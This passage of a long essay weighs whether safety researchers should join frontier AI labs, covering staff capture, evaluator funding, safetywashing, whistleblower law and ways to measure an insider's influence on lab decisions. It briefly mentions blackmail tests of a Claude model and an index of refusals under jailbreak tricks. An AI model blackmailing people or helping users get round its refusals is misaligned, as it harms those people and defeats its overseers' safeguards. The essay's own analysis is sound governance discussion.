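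The Gujarat experiment suggests that who chooses and pays the evaluator matters a great deal, and new state laws mostly leave both to the labs. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, much as the Gujarat factories hired theirs. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for official recognition but doesn't require developers to use a recognized evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate fund to pay evaluators, which is closer to what worked in Gujarat.

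METR has criticised Anthropic harshly even though it depends on the company for access, but nobody knows what METR would publish if a finding threatened to end that access.

### Charities and universities

Canelakes cites estimates that Anthropic's staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion at a price of $95. An AI safety charity that hopes for some of this money has a reason not to offend the donors. But thousands of employees don't all agree, and some may want to fund their employer's critics.

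Money from the company itself is more worrying. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The group may sincerely want every rule it supports and still be slower to support one that Anthropic dislikes. A fair test would be whether it ever opposes Anthropic on something that would cost the company a lot of money.

The timing of a gift also matters, because until a charity has the money, it has to consider what the donor will think of what it says. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but the company describes these promises in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

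Academics depend on AI companies for grants and computing power. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) found that in computer science departments at four leading universities, more than half the faculty whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. They did not measure whether this changed anyone's conclusions. The medical figure of 1.34 is a reasonable warning, but AI research has nothing as standardised as a drug trial to check it with.

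### Lending a lab a good name

Insiders can help a lab just by being there, because people who trust them may come to trust the company. Remmelt Ellen, the critic of Anthropic's founders, raised a version of this objection with 80,000 Hours in 2023. Its job board called lab jobs "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, though some were in IT support and product engineering. Another critic asked whether the organisation's reputation was making the labs look better. 80,000 Hours took down one job but replied that lab work, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. It added that its guide explained the risks. Ellen thought many readers would apply without opening the guide.

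Ellen was probably right about that. A respected safety researcher could also affect a lab more through her reputation than through her work. If her presence persuades ten engineers to join who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier labs, she speeds up the lab at least ten times as much as an average hire, even if she writes no code. Jaan Tallinn's reputation may have had a similar effect on Anthropic's early recruitment.

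Safetywashing goes further by using safety work or safety staff to make a company look safer than it is. Richard Ren and colleagues showed one way this can happen in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely safety test results followed that score across dozens of models. Many safety tests followed it closely, so a lab could simply train a larger model and announce that safety had improved.

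Labs replaced the models in that study long ago, but a good safety score can still mislead even when it comes from real safety work, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did on the blackmail tests. A lab that wants outsiders to believe its safety scores should report how much they improve among equally capable models and on tests it did not train for.

### Whether staff can trust Anthropic

Critics on AI safety forums argued in late 2025 that Anthropic is untrustworthy, and that its staff should demand stronger governance or stop advancing its models. They say Dario Amodei gave early backers, including Dustin Moskovitz and an FTX executive, the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as pushing that frontier. The critics also say Anthropic removed commitments from its responsible scaling policy without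 announcing the changes, including a promise to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Critics also claim that Anthropic softened its opposition to California's SB 1047 because its own staff objected. If so, staff had more influence over that bill than the public record shows. But the critics conclude that Anthropic behaves better than its rivals only because it needs to keep employees who care about safety. Much of this part of their case comes from unnamed sources.

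Some Anthropic employees have replied that staying behind the frontier was a general aim at the time, but never an explicit policy. The backers may have heard a firmer promise than Amodei made. The critics accept that other labs are worse. Since then, Anthropic has let METR in and delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and both decisions would be hard to explain if its leaders cared only about winning. But it has moved away from the governance the critics wanted by giving its founders control of most shareholder votes.

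The dropped commitments are the most convincing part of the case because anyone can compare the documents, though dropping them doesn't prove bad faith. If the critics are also right that Anthropic is careful because its staff insist on it, premise 3 matters even more than it first seems, because the company will stop being careful once it has captured them.

### Frightened staff who stay

The best evidence that labs don't fully capture their employees is that some still say alarming things about the labs. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning while working at Anthropic, and DeepMind staff are petitioning their managers over the right to criticise Google.

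But a lab only needs its staff to think they should keep building AI, even if they also think it is dangerous. Capture could leave a researcher as afraid of AI as before and change only what she thinks should be done about it. She might put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and conclude that her own lab must therefore stay ahead. That conclusion may be right, and some people hold it before they join. But a captured researcher would also believe it, so public expressions of fear are weak evidence of whether someone has been captured. Better evidence against capture would be a senior employee with many unsold shares publicly arguing that her own lab should slow down even if its rivals don't.

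Premise 3 therefore looks partly true. Lab staff can plainly still see danger and talk about it. The results from other fields give good reason to expect some bias when they judge whether their own company should carry on, but nobody has measured how much.

### Safeguards

Before joining a lab, a person can write down what would make her leave. Babcock's experiment supports doing this early, because students who formed an opinion before they had a side disagreed much less. The conditions should describe events an outsider could recognise. "If the company stops being responsible" is too vague, because she will be judging that after years of working there. "If it drops its promise to pause" is specific enough, and would have been met at Anthropic in February 2026. She could still have decided to stay, but she would have had to explain to herself why.

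An outside confidant can hold her to the list. The confidant should have no shares in the lab and no hope of getting its grants, which rules out many people in AI safety. She can't share the company's secrets with her confidant, so the conditions should depend on public facts where possible.

Selling shares on a fixed schedule, as soon as the rules allow, reduces the financial conflict more than pledging them does. The outside savings that 80,000 Hours recommends also make it easier to resign.

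Whistleblower law can't help employees who no longer see anything worth reporting, and it gives limited protection to those who do. California's SB 53 covers a safety warning only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed which employees it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Sayidali and colleagues note that most other states protect only reports of lawbreaking, which is little use when the most serious AI risks often come from legal conduct. New York is an exception, and its attorney general invited AI workers to submit confidential reports in September 2026, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

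A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would offer nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors.

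Britain is changing its law on non-disclosure agreements, but the government's plan covers victims of crime and workplace harassment, not people worried about AI. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, has asked the prime minister for a full ban that also applies to agreements already signed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026). A ban on new agreements alone would not help DeepMind's current staff, whose existing contracts Google has left unchanged.

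## How to measure influence on a lab

An insider's influence is the difference between what the lab did and what it would have done without her. Nobody can observe the latter, so measuring influence means estimating it. Political scientists have the same problem when they measure the influence of lobbyists. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Andreas Dür, 2008) reviews their methods, and most of the difficulties it describes also arise at AI labs.

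### Why the usual evidence misleads

People in a dispute have reasons to misreport who won. A lobbyist may exaggerate her influence to impress the members who pay her, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür notes that in European trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has far more influence than they do, while business lobbyists complain about the campaign groups' power. At a lab, a safety researcher may want to believe that her compromises achieved something, and an executive may want to look responsible without seeming to give in to pressure.

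Success rates overstate influence when people choose easy targets, as climate investors may have done with the companies they handpicked. An insider who requests only what her manager already wants to do can have every request granted without having any influence.

Other evidence makes influence look smaller than it is. Managers may drop a risky plan because they expect safety staff to object, so nobody needs to object. Dür thinks the European Commission anticipates farm lobbies' objections in the same way when it drafts reforms. An insider may also prevent something worse. If a lab would have released a model a month early without her but instead releases it on schedule, outsiders see only a release that she failed to stop.

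### Three verdicts on one delayed release

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 1 March. In January, forty safety staff write to managers saying that people can easily get round the model's safeguards against bioweapons requests, and asking for three months to fix them. The lab releases the model on 1 May. How much of the two-month delay did the staff cause?

One method is to ask the participants. Suppose a lab delays a March release after receiving a letter from its staff. The staff say the letter caused the whole delay, the chief executive says the company always meant to take as long as it needed, and the head of infrastructure says the chips for running the model arrived late. Asking takes little effort and can pick up influence that left no documents, such as a conversation over lunch, but it measures what people believe or want others to believe. The best witness would be someone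 with no reason to credit the staff, such as a product manager who wanted to release in March and admits that the letter changed the date.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a participant's account of Anthropic's policy, shows what this method can provide. Its author helped METR develop and pitch the idea of scaling policies in 2023, and recalls that one goal was to force developers to work urgently on safeguards. This is good evidence of what supporters wanted, but weaker evidence of what the policies achieved, because the author is also defending the decision to change them.

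Another method compares the outcome with what each side wanted. Managers wanted no delay, the staff wanted three months, and the lab delayed for two, so the staff got two-thirds of what they asked for. This method can detect influence that nobody observed. But it also counts delay from other causes, including the late chips, as staff influence, so it tends to overestimate influence.

This method can understate the influence of people with extreme views, though. If one of the forty thought the lab should never release the model, a release in May is almost as far from what she wanted as one in March, even if she did more than anyone to delay it. Dür finds this fault in a version that ranks participants by how close the outcome came to their wishes. That version rated the United States as much less influential over the 1992 climate convention than the European Union or Japan.

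The remaining method is to trace the decision through emails, minutes and interviews. Suppose emails show that the chips were six weeks late, so the lab could not have released the model widely before 12 April. Minutes of a meeting on 10 April show that managers then chose to wait until 1 May so that the staff could finish the safeguards. On this evidence, the staff caused 19 days of delay. But tracing tends to underestimate influence. If nobody had kept minutes on 10 April, a strict researcher would conclude that the staff had no proven effect.

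| Method | Delay credited to the staff | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the staff | 61 days | They exaggerate |
| Asking the chief executive | None | He wants to look independent |
| Comparing the outcome with preferences | Up to 61 days | It includes the late chips |
| Tracing, with the April minutes | 19 days | It may miss private conversations |
| Tracing, without the minutes | None proved | It treats a missing record as a lack of influence |

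Dür recommends combining methods that overestimate influence with methods that underestimate it. Here the best estimate is that the staff delayed the release by 19 days. This excludes the first six weeks of delay, which would have happened anyway, even if managers would gladly have granted the staff that time. The estimate therefore measures the staff's actual effect, which may be smaller than their power to delay a release.

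OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is a real case of this kind. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It also delayed Astra's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

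An investigator who compared the outcome with people's preferences would credit everyone at OpenAI who wanted to slow down, while one who traced the public record would credit the attack and the threshold. But people had to write that threshold into the framework and run the tests on Astra. Safety staff may have caused part of the pause through work they did long before it, without protesting. To know how much, an investigator would have to find out whether OpenAI would have paused as long after the attack if it had never set a threshold.

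### Comparison with other labs

Researchers who study oil companies can compare the companies that investors pressured with dozens that they didn't. This method works badly for AI because there are few frontier labs. Suppose staff protest at one of five labs, and that lab then delays its release longer than the other four. Even if the protest had no effect and the delays were random, this would happen one time in five.

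The labs also influence one another. They hire each other's staff, copy each other's policies and respond to the same incidents. If a rival hears about the protest and also delays its model, the comparison shows no difference between the two labs, although the protest delayed both models.

Studying more decisions would help more than looking for more labs. Dür describes an American project that asked randomly chosen lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. Their answers gave the project 98 issues to study, including many that no journalist would have noticed, and it found that a group's money was a weak predictor of its success. Someone could ask randomly chosen safety staff at each lab about the last request they made, what the lab would have had to give up to grant it, and what happened to it. The answers would include failures and minor successes that nobody announces. Outside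 evaluators who already work inside the labs could do this if the labs agreed.

### Indicators from weak to strong

Some changes are much better evidence of influence than others, mainly because they cost the lab more or are closer to actual harm.

| Indicator, from weak to strong | Main weakness | What was public in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | They cost almost nothing | Nearly all |
| Written policies | Managers can rewrite them | Safety frameworks from five of nine leading companies |
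| Staff and computing power | The lab decides what counts as safety work | A few figures |
| Decisions that cost money or time | The lab may have had other reasons | Some pauses and delays, but few internal discussions |
| Fewer or milder incidents | Labs may miss incidents or get lucky | What labs, victims and reporters disclosed |

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support a pause. But they attached so many conditions, including that rivals in several countries stop at the same time, that the statements committed none of them to anything. If an insider persuaded her employer to make such a statement, that alone changed little.

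Policy changes are easier to check because they have dates. Anthropic's log of changes to its responsible scaling policy shows that in April 2026 the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. An employee who had asked for this in March could point to the entry as evidence of influence, but the log doesn't show who asked for the change or whether it was already planned.

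Figures on computing power are rarer. Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. A single week can't show whether the share is rising, and Anthropic decided what to count. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says outside evaluators will monitor figures like these. If the evaluators publish the same figure every few months, it will become one of the best public indicators.

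Incidents are the most direct measure of safety but the hardest to interpret. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, notes that the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had missed for eleven months. During that time, its safety record would have looked better than it was. A lab that improves its monitoring will find more incidents and may look less safe as a result. A fairer comparison would adjust for how much people used the models and check whether the lab found its own failures or learned of them from someone else.

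The stronger indicators are also harder to credit to one person. Colleagues can usually tell who drafted a policy, but not who prevented an accident.

### What the scorecards measure

The best-known scorecard for labs is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the latest edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on six subjects, using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A+ is 4.3). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI). The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system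 was eroding before governments had replaced it.

The index is useful for finding gaps. In the index's survey, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing its model only after many of its own teams were already using it. Only the Chinese company Z.ai said how many technical safety staff it had, and its answer was "10+". An insider could try to change either practice at her company, and the next survey might show whether it had changed.

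It is much less useful for measuring anyone's influence. The overall grade averages the six subjects, so openness counts as much as preparation for catastrophe. A company that raised its information-sharing grade from C to B+ would gain about 0.2 points overall, more than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, without making any model safer. The institute also has to take most company reports as true, and can't always tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing what it does.

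Small grade changes between editions mean even less. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but the institute had added two indicators and one reviewer in between. Reviewers choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before that summer's break-ins and training pauses.

Two scorecards from December grade models instead of companies. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests, even when users try common tricks to get around a refusal, while still answering harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker of how safely models behave as agents. Results varied widely, and open-weight models did worst. Someone who works on refusals could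 compare her lab's score before and after a change she made. These scores don't measure whether the lab guards its weights or would delay releasing a dangerous model.

Risk reports contain more detail, but they are also easy to misread. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This could mean that its models had become more dangerous, or that someone had persuaded the company to describe the danger more honestly, in which case that person's success would look like a decline in safety.

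### A break-even sum

Even a well-measured change helps only if it lowers risk by more than the insider's work adds, as premise 4 requires. The following sum shows how much she needs to achieve, using invented inputs. Suppose an extra year of preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. An ordinary hire brings AI forward by about 4 hours, by the earlier estimate, so she adds

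(4 / 8,760) × 2 percentage points ≈ 0.0009 percentage points

That is a chance of about 1 in 100,000, and she has to lower the risk by the same amount to break even. A founder who brings AI forward by three months adds half a percentage point (1 in 200) to the risk, and has to lower it by that much to break even.

Both inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table shows the reduction in risk each person needs to achieve.

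| Value of an extra year | Hire, 0.4 hours | Hire, 4 hours | Hire, 40 hours | Founder, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 points | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 20 points | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 20 |

The highest figure for the hire is 10,000 times the lowest, so the calculation can't determine whether a particular job is good. It does show what someone would have to believe to justify taking it. Suppose that all the safety work at the labs lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and that 1,000 people share the credit equally. Each then lowers it by 1 in 100,000, which is almost exactly enough to break even. On these assumptions, an engineer who contributes nothing to safety doesn't break even, and a founder would need credit for half of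 the total reduction to do so.

If the lab's research also stopped during the 19-day delay caused by the imagined protest, the forty staff together slowed the lab by 456 hours, or about 11 hours each. That is more than the 4 hours by which each of them sped it up. But if the lab kept training its next model while the finished one waited, the delay offset very little of the speedup, and its main benefit was the better safeguards.

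Changing how a lab uses its chips might matter far more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can move computing power from customers to safety research. If full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power early cuts the chance to 51 per cent; if the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. On those figures, someone who makes such a shift 0.1 percentage points more likely lowers the risk by between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 4,000, many times what an ordinary hire needs. But these results depend on how fast the model assumes safety research reduces danger, and nobody has measured that rate.

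### The same person outside the lab

The lab job has to do more than offset the acceleration, because she could have done something else. Suppose that in a government job she would make it 0.1 percentage points more likely that the government adopts a rule which lowers the risk by 1 percentage point. The government job would then lower the risk by 1 in 100,000 in expectation. The lab job is the better choice only if it lowers the risk by more than 2 in 100,000, half to offset the acceleration and half to match the government job.

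If she would be ten times as effective in government, the lab job has to achieve 11 in 100,000, and the acceleration hardly matters. An ordinary hire should therefore probably worry less about her four hours of acceleration and spend more time comparing jobs. For founders, the acceleration is large enough to matter more than most alternatives.

Governments have recently shown more power over releases than safety staff have. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. The government had earlier restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes three bills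 in Congress that would let a new regulator block dangerous models.

That power belongs to the government, and a new official may have very little of it. She is also replaceable, and her superiors may care more about foreign hackers than about losing control of AI. Congress may not pass any of the bills, but if it creates a regulator, that regulator will need people who understand frontier models, and few people do.

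An evaluator has less formal power than a lab employee but makes up a larger share of a small team. METR had six people inside Anthropic that autumn, so one more would have enlarged the team by a sixth, while one more researcher at a lab with 2,000 would enlarge it by 0.05%. Evaluators can also leave a clearer record of their influence than most lab employees can. After criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR said it expected the company to revise the public version. It published both its original review and an updated one with an account of the differences, so readers can see what changed.

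### A record made in advance

An insider can get better evidence of her own influence if she starts collecting it before she knows how things will turn out. She writes down each important request, what it would cost the lab, and the chance that the lab would do it anyway. She also sets a date for checking. For example:

| Request made on 1 January | Cost to the lab | Chance without her | Review date |
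|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of a safety test | A few days' work | 70 per cent | 1 April |
| Let outsiders test models before most staff use them | Perhaps two weeks per model | 20 per cent | 1 July |
| Double the safety team's share of computing power | Fewer experiments for other teams | 10 per cent | 31 December |

These chances add up to one, so she expects the lab to grant one of the three requests even without her. If it only publishes the test results, she has no evidence of influence, but if it grants all three requests, she has some.

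A longer record of requests gives better evidence of an employee's influence. Suppose she makes ten requests that each require the lab to give something up, and she thinks each had a 20 per cent chance of being granted anyway. Without any influence, she should expect the lab to grant two. The chance of it granting five or more would be only about 3 per cent, provided that the decisions are independent and her forecasts are right. Her forecasts may be too low, because low forecasts make her look more influential. A colleague who gains nothing from her success should therefore make separate forecasts, ideally before hearing hers.

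She could run an experiment with small requests, but not with anything urgent. She picks two that seem equally likely to succeed, tosses a coin to decide which one to press, and leaves the other alone until the review date. After a dozen pairs, she can compare how often the lab did the things she pressed for with how often it did the others unprompted.

The record should also include plans that managers dropped after asking her opinion, and the worse decisions she believes she prevented. She should write these down within days, while colleagues can still confirm or dispute them. Most of the record will be confidential, so it has to stay on the company's systems, but she can put the review dates in her own calendar. If after 18 months the lab has granted her requests that required it to give something up no more often than the forecasts predicted, she should reconsider jobs outside the lab.
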